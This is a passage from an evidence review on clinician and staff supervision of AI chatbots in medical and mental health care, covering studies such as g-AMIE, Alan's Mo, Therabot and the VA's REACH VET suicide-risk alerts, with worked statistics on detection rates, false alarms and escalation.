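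Checking output with a second AI costs less than using a second clinician, but it works poorly without careful design. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) compared ways of finding faults in mental health chatbots' replies. The study used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a checker finds most faults and raises few false alarms. Language models acting as judges scored 0.169, and individual human annotators scored 0.536. A method that added clinically chosen features and conventional machine learning reached 0.717 for invented statements and 0.637 for omissions.

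This is direct evidence about error detection in the relevant kind of text. It suggests that the simplest arrangement, in which one language model checks another, works poorly, and the human score isn't high either. But the checkers worked alone. A clinician who knows that software has already read a draft might find more errors with its help, or fewer if she relaxes.

### Fewer drafts

Limiting how many drafts a clinician reviews is probably the most obvious remedy, but it has the least evidence. None of these experiments compared clinicians who reviewed few drafts with clinicians who reviewed many. The physicians in Biro's study reviewed only 18 drafts and still missed two thirds of the errors, so a small batch is evidently not enough on its own.

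The time needed to check a draft may matter more than the number of drafts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer can check the spelling of a drug in seconds, but she has to read the past month's records to judge whether a reply suits a patient who has become quieter over that time. A quota based on easy drafts gives her a reason to skip the reading that difficult ones need. A limit on the number of drafts might make her feel less rushed, but someone would have to count the errors she caught to find out whether it improved her checking.

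### Real errors and real patients

Planted errors are much more common in these experiments than dangerous errors should be in a working service. Four of Biro's 18 drafts were faulty, as were half of the recommendations in the trials of diagnostic advice. If one draft in 500 were dangerous, a psychiatrist who approves 200 a shift would see a dangerous one every two or three shifts. The research on vigilance suggests that she would miss a larger share of them than she would in an experiment.

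Volunteers also know that researchers are observing them, which probably makes them more careful than usual. But they know that no patient will come to harm, and they have never met the people in the messages. A family doctor who remembered the child might have telephoned at once. These conditions could raise or lower the share of errors that volunteers miss, so a service shouldn't assume that its own clinicians miss two thirds, or that they miss fewer.

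Clinicians also accept wrong output in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate was lower than in Biro's simulation, but the task was different and the technology much older.

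Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, but a patient's account changes as she talks. The 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mostly measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. The errors planted in these experiments may also become outdated quickly. When researchers insert a wrong diagnosis into ChatGPT's advice, they choose a mistake that experts can agree on, but a newer model's own mistakes may be subtler.

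A service can check its own reviewers by asking a second clinician to read a random sample of approved drafts, without telling her what the first reviewer changed. Any dangerous replies she finds are evidence of how often reviewers miss errors with real patients and a normal workload. She will miss some errors too, so the true number is likely to be higher than her count.

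## Studies of AI that talks to patients under human supervision

A few research teams have let AI talk to people under the supervision of clinicians or trained staff, rather than work from written cases. The studies differ mainly in when a human could step in. In one Google study, a physician had to approve all individual advice before the patient saw it, and in another, a physician watched every chat live. The French health insurer Alan and the developers of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, had people check the AI's messages after patients could read them. Of these four studies, only the Therabot trial treated people for mental health problems and measured whether they got better.

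### Questions now, advice later

An AI can interview patients on its own and still leave the decisions to a doctor, provided it gives no advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of AMIE. It takes the patient's history but must not offer a diagnosis or any recommendation specific to that patient, such as a drug, a test or a lifestyle change.

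One part of g-AMIE interviews the patient, lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them. Before each reply goes out, another part checks it for individual advice and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. Both parts run on the same base model, so they may miss some of the same problems. At the end of the interview, g-AMIE summarises the patient's account, lets the patient correct the summary and explains that a physician will see the transcript. It then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both alongside the transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

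Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then reviewed and edited the notes without knowing whether a person or software had written them. Independent physicians rated the results.

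g-AMIE gave no individual advice in 90.0% of cases. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants managed 91.7%, and the physicians 71.7%. In the six conversations where g-AMIE slipped, the rater never thought it had definitely given advice. A typical borderline case was a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of his blood pressure. Only one person rated each conversation, though, and the boundary is unclear. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations for advice, their agreement was 80%.

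The AI also took fuller histories, covering 64.2% of the warning signs examiners had listed for each case, against 40.0% and 51.7% in the two groups of clinicians. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These results don't show that the clinicians would do worse in their own clinics, because in the study they were typing instead of talking, had no training in the method, and had to hold back the advice a doctor would normally give during the conversation.

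### What the physicians' edits did

Across the three groups, the reviewing physicians saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. They accepted g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases.

The reviewers' edits rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses. Out of 60 cases, the edited diagnosis was better than the original in four (6.7%), worse in 13 (21.7%) and about as good in the other 43.

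The same reviewers helped more when a person had written the draft, improving 12 of the 60 diagnoses from the early-career physicians and 10 of the 60 from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One reason is that those drafts had more room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues suggest regression towards the mean as an explanation, since almost any change to a very good draft is likely to make it worse. The pattern also fits the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people tended to worsen the answers of an AI that was better at the task than they were.

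Besides trying to improve the diagnosis, the physicians often added advice to seek more urgent care and consistently corrected details that the software had invented. In one case, g-AMIE had overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so understated the chance of an inflamed gallbladder. The edits also improved follow-up arrangements but made the choice of tests worse. The independent physicians thought that the reviewers had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

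The reviewers may have had nothing to add, since they read the same transcript the software had used and couldn't call the patient with further questions. In interviews, several complained that the system gave them too few ways to make contact or escalate. A psychiatrist reviewing a real intake interview may know that the patient stopped taking his lithium last spring, or she can phone his sister. Such information could improve a draft even when rereading the transcript would not.

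This is good evidence that a doctor's approval doesn't automatically improve an AI's work. It is much weaker evidence about rare and dangerous mistakes, the main reason to require approval, because 60 invented cases contain too few of them.

The study's estimate of time saved is also uncertain. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study rather than a control group. Physicians rarely consult by text, and the saving might be smaller or disappear in a comparison with phone calls. The reviewing physicians also spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from human colleagues, probably because its notes were longer, and they described the work as a considerable effort.

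For a mental health service, this design suits intake much better than therapy. Software could ask a new patient about sleep, alcohol and earlier episodes, and leave the treatment plan to a clinician. But a therapy chatbot that wasn't allowed to tailor its responses to the patient would have nothing useful to say. Even at intake, the service would need an exception for emergencies. If a patient mentions an overdose, the software can't just record it for a physician to read later.

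### A physician at every chat

Brodeur and colleagues ran the next AMIE study, which used live monitoring, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients its suggested diagnoses before anyone had checked them, which made live supervision more important.

Seven physicians shared the supervision. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed every transcript to make sure that the supervision worked. Supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up three times, during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when to seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

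The count of zero therefore depends on what qualifies as an intervention. Leaving out a warning about when to go to hospital isn't serious enough to stop a chat if a physician will give the warning in the debrief. Without the physician, the patient might have gone home without it.

The researchers had excluded patients who booked for a mental health problem, but one still got in because the appointment record gave a different reason. The problem emerged only during the chat, and the patient then left the study. Any service that excludes mental health from its AI's remit should expect the same, because people often book for headaches or tiredness and only later mention that they want to die.

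In interviews afterwards, five of the supervisors said that once the technology worked, they mostly just observed. One risk they could imagine was that AMIE would validate a patient's health anxiety too readily, which is a reasonable worry about software designed to listen and explain. Getting the technology to work was harder. Patients needed a computer to share their screens, so people with only a phone couldn't take part, and roughly 7% of those enrolled dropped out because of device problems. A service that copied this design would need one physician for each conversation, plus time to help patients log in.

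### None in a hundred

A study of 100 chats with no safety stops does not prove that the system is safe. If a fraction *p* of all such chats would need stopping, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. A system that needs stopping in 1% of chats would therefore have a 37% chance of completing the study without a stop.

If *p* is 3%, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is just under 5%, the level at which researchers conventionally start to rule a possibility out. Under the rule of three, when an event has not happened in *n* cases, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3 divided by *n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.) For 100 chats the limit is 3%, or up to 300 stops a year in a service that holds 10,000 chats a year.

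The 3% figure is an upper limit. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 chats can't show that. The team would have to watch 3,000 chats without a stop to be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 needs stopping. Constant physician attention is an excellent way to protect the patients in a study, but using it to measure safety at that scale would take an enormous amount of physician time.

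The rule also assumes that the cases are alike and that observers notice every event. The Boston cases weren't quite alike, because after 50 chats the researchers replaced AMIE's base model with a faster one when replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality. But each version had only about 50 chats without a stop, so the limit for each is about 6%. The study gives no limit for mental health complaints or emergencies because it included neither.

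### Fifteen minutes to object

Alan's members can message a doctor through its app from early morning until midnight. In 2024 the company added Mo, a chatbot that answers medical questions under a doctor's supervision. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté et al., 2024) describes three weeks of its use that autumn. Patients chose whether to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If they chose Mo, its replies appeared immediately, and a general practitioner had to rate each one within 15 minutes. The lowest rating hid the message from the patient and required the doctor to take over. The doctor could also stop Mo at any moment, and it would not rejoin the conversation. When the chat ended, the doctor reviewed all of it and wrote to the patient.

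Doctors gave 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages a positive rating. They rated 45 as poor and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that those three caused no harm. In one of the 298 completed conversations, the doctor noted inaccuracies that could have been dangerous.

Mo typically replied within seconds and patients in about a minute, and Mo sent around four messages per conversation. At that pace, a conversation could finish in five or six minutes, well before the fifteen-minute deadline for checking its first message. Doctors may often have checked sooner, but the deadline didn't guarantee that anyone would interrupt a bad conversation. The safeguard patients could count on was the doctor's message at the end. That is probably enough for a question about a rash, but it would be a poor safeguard for someone deciding whether to swallow the rest of a packet of pills.

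Alan seems to have recognised this, because Mo was not meant to deal with mental distress. It classified 640 of 1,566 conversations as outside its scope because they concerned insurance and paperwork or because the patient showed signs of distress that required a human. But this meant the software made the first safety decision. If it missed the distress in a message about insomnia, the doctor's check would be the next chance to notice it.

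The ratings have the weakness that Biro's experiment exposed, because the doctor who supervised a conversation also judged its quality. If she overlooked a mistake in a message, the results would count that message as good. Alan funded the study and employs five of its six authors. The study's safety figures would be more credible if outside doctors had reread a sample of the conversations.

The study also randomly assigned patients, and those whom Alan offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who saw only doctors (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). Both groups trusted the information about equally and felt equally well understood. Only a fifth of patients gave ratings. More importantly, patients who used Mo also heard from a doctor, who confirmed or added to its advice. The result therefore supports offering Mo with a doctor reviewing its advice, but doesn't show how patients would feel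 about Mo alone.

### Therabot

The Therabot trial raises the same problem in therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained the chatbot on dialogues that experts wrote or selected to reflect evidence-based therapy, including CBT. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through social media advertisements. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it for the first four. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

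Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them, according to the National Elf Service's review of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Crisis Now adds that Therabot had three built-in safeguards for high-risk chats. Users could keep talking to it in a crisis, and it would try to help. Vedadi and colleagues describe a system that could pass a conversation to a clinician within minutes.

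Staff intervened 28 times. Fifteen interventions were for safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 corrected something the chatbot had said, such as medical advice it should not have given. At least 13 bad replies therefore reached participants before staff could stop them. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or more than 27,000 in total, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. Nobody knows how many bad replies staff read but did not correct.

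Therabot users' scores for depression on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 6.13 points in four weeks, compared with 2.63 points for people on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. The differences between the groups in anxiety and in concerns about weight were also large by the usual standards, at around 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. Those percentages are less informative because they include improvement that would have happened without Therabot. In the first four weeks, the average fall in depression scores on the waiting list was more than 40% of the fall in the Therabot group.

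The National Elf Service points to other limits. Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, about 60% had a university degree, and around a quarter were already receiving other treatment. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since people on it know they are getting nothing. Heinz and colleagues call for trials comparing the chatbot with an active alternative and with a similar amount of time with a therapist.

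### The chatbot or the people behind it

Staff interventions probably explain little of the improvement in symptoms, because there were only 28 of them. If the groups were evenly matched, about 70 people in the Therabot group had depression. Even if each intervention had gone to a different one of those 70 people and lowered their PHQ-9 score by five points, the group's average would have fallen by only two points, well short of the 3.5-point gap between Therabot and the waiting list. That assumption is very generous, since a message withdrawing some medical advice is unlikely to relieve depression.

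Staff could also have influenced the results indirectly. Patients who know that a person will read their conversations may take them more seriously or feel safe enough to try a difficult exercise, but they may also hide things they would tell a machine. The trial can't separate these effects from the chatbot's, because staff supervised Therabot for everyone who used it.

The safety record, however, clearly reflects the work of the chatbot and staff together. Someone judged fifteen times that a participant needed more help than Therabot was giving. Perhaps most of those people would have been fine without it, but a company that released the same chatbot without staff could not cite this trial as evidence that it was safe. Dartmouth reports that the researchers also warn that such software can become dangerous for users in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

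It would also be very hard for staff to closely read the messages of everyone who needs treatment. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, who co-led the trial, estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If all 1,600 used Therabot as much as the trial's participants did, they would send 416,000 messages. A large service would therefore have to let software choose most of the messages that staff read.

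### Trials that read only the alerts

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of a chatbot from Spring Health, an American mental health company. In autumn 2025, 125 adults with at least mild depression or anxiety had access to the chatbot for two weeks. Software screened each message on arrival for signs of self-harm, harm to others or harm from others. Study clinicians reviewed each flagged transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the participant.

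Ten participants triggered an alert, and the clinicians phoned none of them. Five alerts concerned self-harm, but those participants had mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack or the loss of a relative, or had described a risk factor such as feeling like a burden. By the rule of three, no calls among 125 people is compatible with a true call rate of up to 2.4%. The researchers had excluded anyone with recent thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so that limit applies only to people at fairly low risk.

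Depression and anxiety each fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The study had no comparison group, and participants could earn up to $275 for taking part, so these figures are weak evidence that the chatbot works.

The numbers of interventions in these studies vary widely once they are put on the same scale.

| Study | People who used the AI | Typical use | Human interventions | Per 100 people |
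|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 | One chat | 3 remarks, no stops | 3 |
| Lizée and colleagues | 340 | One chat | 3 hidden messages | 1 |
| Heinz and colleagues | 106 | About 6 hours over several weeks | 15 for safety, 13 corrections | 26 |
| Graupensperger and colleagues | 125 | About 2.4 hours over two weeks | No phone calls after 10 alerts | 0 |

A study may record few problems because its chatbot behaved well, because its users were less ill, or because fewer people were reading, so the counts don't establish that Therabot was the most dangerous of these systems. Therabot's users had clinical symptoms, talked to it for hours, and could say they were suicidal without having to leave the study, and its staff read everything. At Spring Health, software screened participants' messages but not the chatbot's replies, so the monitoring could not directly detect the kind of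 mistake that Therabot's staff corrected 13 times.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an adverse event. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a chatbot used alongside group CBT for students, reports no serious adverse events and no alerts about harmful replies. Therapists could follow the exchanges, and the software flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for a person to follow up. The same paper says the Therabot trial had no adverse events, although that trial's staff intervened 15 times over safety. Both can be true if expressing suicidal thoughts doesn't count as an adverse event unless someone comes to harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such studies, found that none defined adverse events and only two reported a formal process for monitoring them. Without an agreed definition, claims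 that a chatbot caused no adverse events are almost impossible to compare across studies.

Other trials control the chatbot in ways that have little to do with reading its replies. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial with young adults in China, researchers opened access to the chatbot only for scheduled sessions. This made the timing comparable with human therapy and prevented participants from using the chatbot alone in the middle of the night. The chatbot ran on a model from 2023, so its performance is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

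Some newer trials use tougher comparisons than a waiting list. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. That design can help show whether a specialised chatbot has any benefit over a general one, but not what supervision adds to either.

To find out whether closer supervision makes a chatbot safer, researchers would have to vary the supervision. They could give all participants the same chatbot, with staff reading every conversation for half of them and only flagged conversations for the other half. Independent clinicians could later read a random sample from both halves and count the dangerous replies and missed crises. Leaving one group with no protection would be unethical, but the flags-only group would have at least as much protection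 as ordinary users of the many services that already rely on flags alone. The trial would need thousands of participants to detect a difference in rare events, so it would probably have to run inside a working service.

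## Risk alerts and what happens after them

A service that relies on flags needs more than accurate detection. A person or system must detect that a patient may be in danger and alert someone who can help. That person must respond in time and have the authority to act and somewhere to send the patient. Escalation can fail at any of these points. An accurate alert may go to a therapist who is on holiday, or a nurse may phone a suicidal man within minutes and then find that the local crisis team can't see him until Thursday.

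Some patients are missed at each step from detection to care, and these losses multiply. Suppose software detects 90% of patients in danger, staff open 80% of those alerts in time, they reach 75% of the patients they try to contact, and 90% of those patients can get the care they need. Only about 49% of the patients in danger would then get help.

### How many alerts are real

When danger is rare, most alerts will be false even if the software is good. Suppose patients are in danger in 50 of 10,000 conversations, or 0.5%. Software with a sensitivity of 90% flags 45 of those 50 conversations and misses five. If its specificity is 98%, it also flags 2% of the 9,950 safe conversations, which adds 199 false alarms. Staff receive 244 alerts, of which about 18% are real.

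In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that involve danger, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alerts that are real is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). On a crisis line where 20% of people were in danger, the same software would produce 1,800 real alerts and 160 false ones, so 92% would be real. The results a company quotes from a crisis line are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect on a wellness app.

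A service can usually catch more cases by lowering the alert threshold, but it will also get more false alarms. The table compares the example above with two other settings, using invented but plausible figures, and assumes that staff spend ten minutes on each alert.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
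| High | 70% | 99.5% | 35 | 15 | 50 | 41% | 14 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 98% | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% | 41 hours |
| Low | 98% | 90% | 49 | 1 | 995 | 5% | 174 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more people in danger and takes 133 more hours of work. That is about 33 hours per person, which many managers would be willing to pay for. The calculation assumes, however, that staff read the thousandth alert as carefully as the tenth. If they overlooked four real cases because 95% of their alerts were false, the low threshold would catch no more people than the middle one.

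### Sorting a queue of messages

Software can also shorten the wait for help by moving urgent messages to the front of a queue. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* describes a system that a large telehealth network uses to find crisis messages in its patients' chats. The system filters messages by key words, then uses a statistical model to score those that remain. Before the network introduced it, it took about nine hours for a crisis specialist to assess such a message. Afterwards, the daily median was 8 to 13 minutes.

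In a month with 102,471 messages, the system caught 98% of potential crises, and 66% of its alerts were real. In an earlier test on 481 messages, 35% of its alerts were real, so the false-alarm rate can vary widely even within one network. The system looked for domestic violence, self-injury and threats to others as well as suicidal thoughts. The timing figures cover only the wait for a specialist's assessment, so they don't show how soon anyone spoke to the patient. The key-word filter would also miss the woman who took two extra tablets and wrote that "it all goes quiet for a while", unless someone had thought to include words like hers.

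Alerts can have several levels of urgency. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes software that sorts posts on ReachOut.com, a peer-support forum, into four groups. Moderators can leave green posts to other members. They wait to see whether members answer amber posts, and step in if nobody does. They should answer red posts as soon as possible, and crisis posts may also require the forum's emergency procedure. Amber, red and crisis posts stay on a to-do list until a moderator responds. This is safer than an email alert, which a moderator can open and then forget to answer.

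On a crisis line, a person usually detects the risk. According to *Text Psychometrics*, counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American text service, ask in turn about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means, and whether the person might act within 48 hours. If the risk is high, the counsellor involves a supervisor, who may contact emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and they can't agree on a safety plan or calm the situation. Software could alert the supervisor earlier or provide a second risk assessment.

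This procedure depends on the counsellor asking the questions. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* reports that crisis services vary widely in how consistently they follow risk assessment guidelines, and that counsellors are in short supply. *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) plans to analyse the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line for signs of imminent risk, but had not yet deployed the system.

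### What chatbots detect

Chatbots seem to recognise suicide risk best when it is obvious. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts about very high and very low risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. None of 29 commercial chatbots tested met the criteria for an adequate response.

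This is a serious weakness because a service most needs a good threshold for the cases in between. Almost any system should react to a man who writes that he will kill himself tonight. A man who writes that his family would be better off without him may be in danger, or he may be describing how depression has felt for years. Someone has to ask him which it is, and a chatbot that treats both cases alike will alert staff to both or to neither.

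Tests of chatbots also go out of date quickly. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* studied Bard, Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT 3.5, all of which have since been replaced, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. All three gave a hotline number, though only Bing's chatbot gave 988, the American crisis number, and none addressed how lethal the person's intentions might be. Checking for a hotline number is therefore a poor test of safety, since all three would have passed.

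Far fewer studies describe what happens after detection. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, reviewed 24 reports on chatbots that offer psychological support to people with cancer. Fifteen reports mentioned human or expert oversight, but only eight mentioned escalation or referral in a crisis, and only four assessed, or planned to assess, safety or adverse events. Some of the other chatbots may have had escalation procedures that the reports didn't mention, but a hospital choosing a chatbot would still have to ask what it does when a patient says she has stopped her chemotherapy because she wants to die.

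Spring Health's pilot came closer to testing the whole process from alert to care, but none of its alerts led to a phone call, so it didn't test whether staff could reach someone in danger or find care for them.

### A pop-up or an icon

Clinicians can miss an accurate alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of warning clinicians in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When a patient checked in, software used the medical record to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. The estimate was 2% or higher in 596 of 7,732 visits. In about half of those visits, chosen at random, a warning popped up on the clinician's screen. In the others, the only warning was a note in the patient's summary panel.

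Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive note. They recorded an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive note, so some of the assessments they decided on were either not done or not recorded. A year earlier, without either alert, the same clinics had recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The passive note therefore seems to have had no benefit, although comparing different years is less reliable than comparing randomised groups.

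The model's average predicted risk was just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the next month. Walsh and colleagues found none in the medical records. The records may have missed attempts that other hospitals treated, but a gap that large suggests the model overestimated risk in these clinics. If so, it is harder to criticise the clinicians who saw the pop-up and chose not to act on it.

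The trial was too small to show whether the extra assessments prevented suicide attempts. Walsh and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention because they see too many alerts. A pop-up that works well in a six-month trial may work less well when doctors also get pop-ups about drug interactions, overdue vaccinations and billing codes. The alert came with a risk assessment form, but the researchers left treatment recommendations to future versions. A neurologist who learns that her patient has a suicide plan needs to know which psychiatrist to call and whether that psychiatrist will answer.

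### A team that staff rarely called

Hospitals have faced a similar problem with patients whose physical condition suddenly worsens. A medical emergency team is a group of doctors and nurses whom ward staff can call before a patient's heart stops. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the MERIT trial, in which 12 Australian hospitals introduced such teams and 11 carried on as before. Each team had at least one doctor and one nurse from the emergency department or intensive care, so it had the skill and authority to treat patients on the spot.

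During four months of preparation, hospital staff attended lectures, watched videos and had the criteria for calling the team attached to their identity badges. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without the teams. Yet among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care totalled 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

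Low use is one explanation. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, point out that the researchers left each hospital to keep up awareness after the preparation period and did not check how well it was using the system. But Chrysochoou and Gunn think the most likely explanation is that the trial was too small, because it would have needed more than 100 hospitals to detect the 30% reduction the researchers were looking for. They report that staff at their own hospital, which uses such teams, widely believe the teams save lives. That belief is weak evidence, like the confidence of the attending physicians in Finn's ward-round trial.

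The criteria also missed many patients. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that fewer than half of the patients who went urgently to intensive care in MERIT had met them. If staff called the team for only 30% of those who had met the criteria, the system worked as intended for fewer than 15% of urgent admissions. The protocol adds that in both groups of hospitals, about 90% of patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care doctors. Ward staff evidently had another way to get help, so the low number of calls doesn't mean that the other patients went without it.

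The same thing could happen in a mental health service that uses a chatbot. Software can send the alert automatically, so nobody has to decide to call. But the therapist who receives it still has to decide whether to act, and she may prefer to wait for the patient's next appointment.

### From a flag to a phone call

The VA has been more successful at getting staff to act on alerts. Its REACH VET programme, which began in 2017, uses a statistical model to scan medical records every month and flag the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk of suicide. A coordinator sees their names on a dashboard and tells each patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment and contacts the patient. In Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Matthew Miller, the VA's head of suicide prevention, describes the call as an unscripted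 conversation in which staff mention the elevated risk, offer resources and ask what the veteran thinks would help.

One reason to use medical records is that patients don't always report suicidal thoughts. The last question on the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. VA patients who report such thoughts are at higher risk of suicide, but 72% of suicides were among patients who had reported none, according to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by VA researcher McCarthy. Some may have hidden their thoughts, and others may not have had any when they filled in the form.

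Staff record each step in a standard note, so managers can see where the process breaks down. The 2017 and 2018 figures below come from *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), and the 2021 figures come from McCarthy's slides. The last row combines the two rows above it.

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
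|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Contact attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Flagged patients whom staff reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

In the programme's early weeks, two thirds of flagged patients were never contacted as a result. Reducing that share to about one in eight took more than four years, which suggests that services shouldn't expect an escalation procedure to work from the day it launches. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams still made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond.

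### Fewer attempts, no clear effect on deaths

Measuring the benefit of REACH VET is difficult because the model flags people when they are doing worst, and many would have improved anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore applied the model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find similar patients whom nobody had contacted in response to a flag. They also followed patients whose scores were just below the cut-off, both before and after the programme began.

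Among flagged patients, the share with a documented suicide attempt fell by ten percentage points between the six months before the flag and the six months after it. Among similar patients in the earlier period, it fell by seven points. Among patients just below the cut-off, it fell by four points, compared with three in the earlier period. Subtracting these trends leaves an apparent programme effect of (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or two points. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimate a reduction of 5%. The exact size is doubtful because a simple adjustment changed the estimate so much, but both estimates favour the programme. Patients also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits.

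The extra care was modest. Flagged patients completed an average of about 0.3 more outpatient appointments over six months than expected. Among flagged patients with no safety plan in the previous two years, 17% had a new one within six months, compared with 13% of similar patients before the programme.

Deaths from suicide did not clearly change. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and estimated a hazard ratio of 0.92, where a value below 1 means fewer deaths. The confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the programme could have reduced the suicide rate among flagged patients by almost a third, had no effect, or increased it by almost a quarter. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

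Even perfect follow-up would have prevented few suicides among VA patients, because most occur among patients who are not flagged. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, reconstructed the model's scores for five months of 2018. The model flagged about 6,276 patients a month, of whom an average of 3.4, or about one in 1,850, died by suicide within 30 days. Preventing all of these deaths would have reduced monthly suicides from 179 to about 176.

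The model looks better when suicide attempts are counted along with deaths. The flagged group has about 325 attempts and deaths a month, or one for every 19 patients. Flagging the top 1% would find more people, but staff would have ten times as many patients to contact. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that by using a different model for recently hospitalised patients, the VA could find three times as many people who go on to die by suicide with the same effort.

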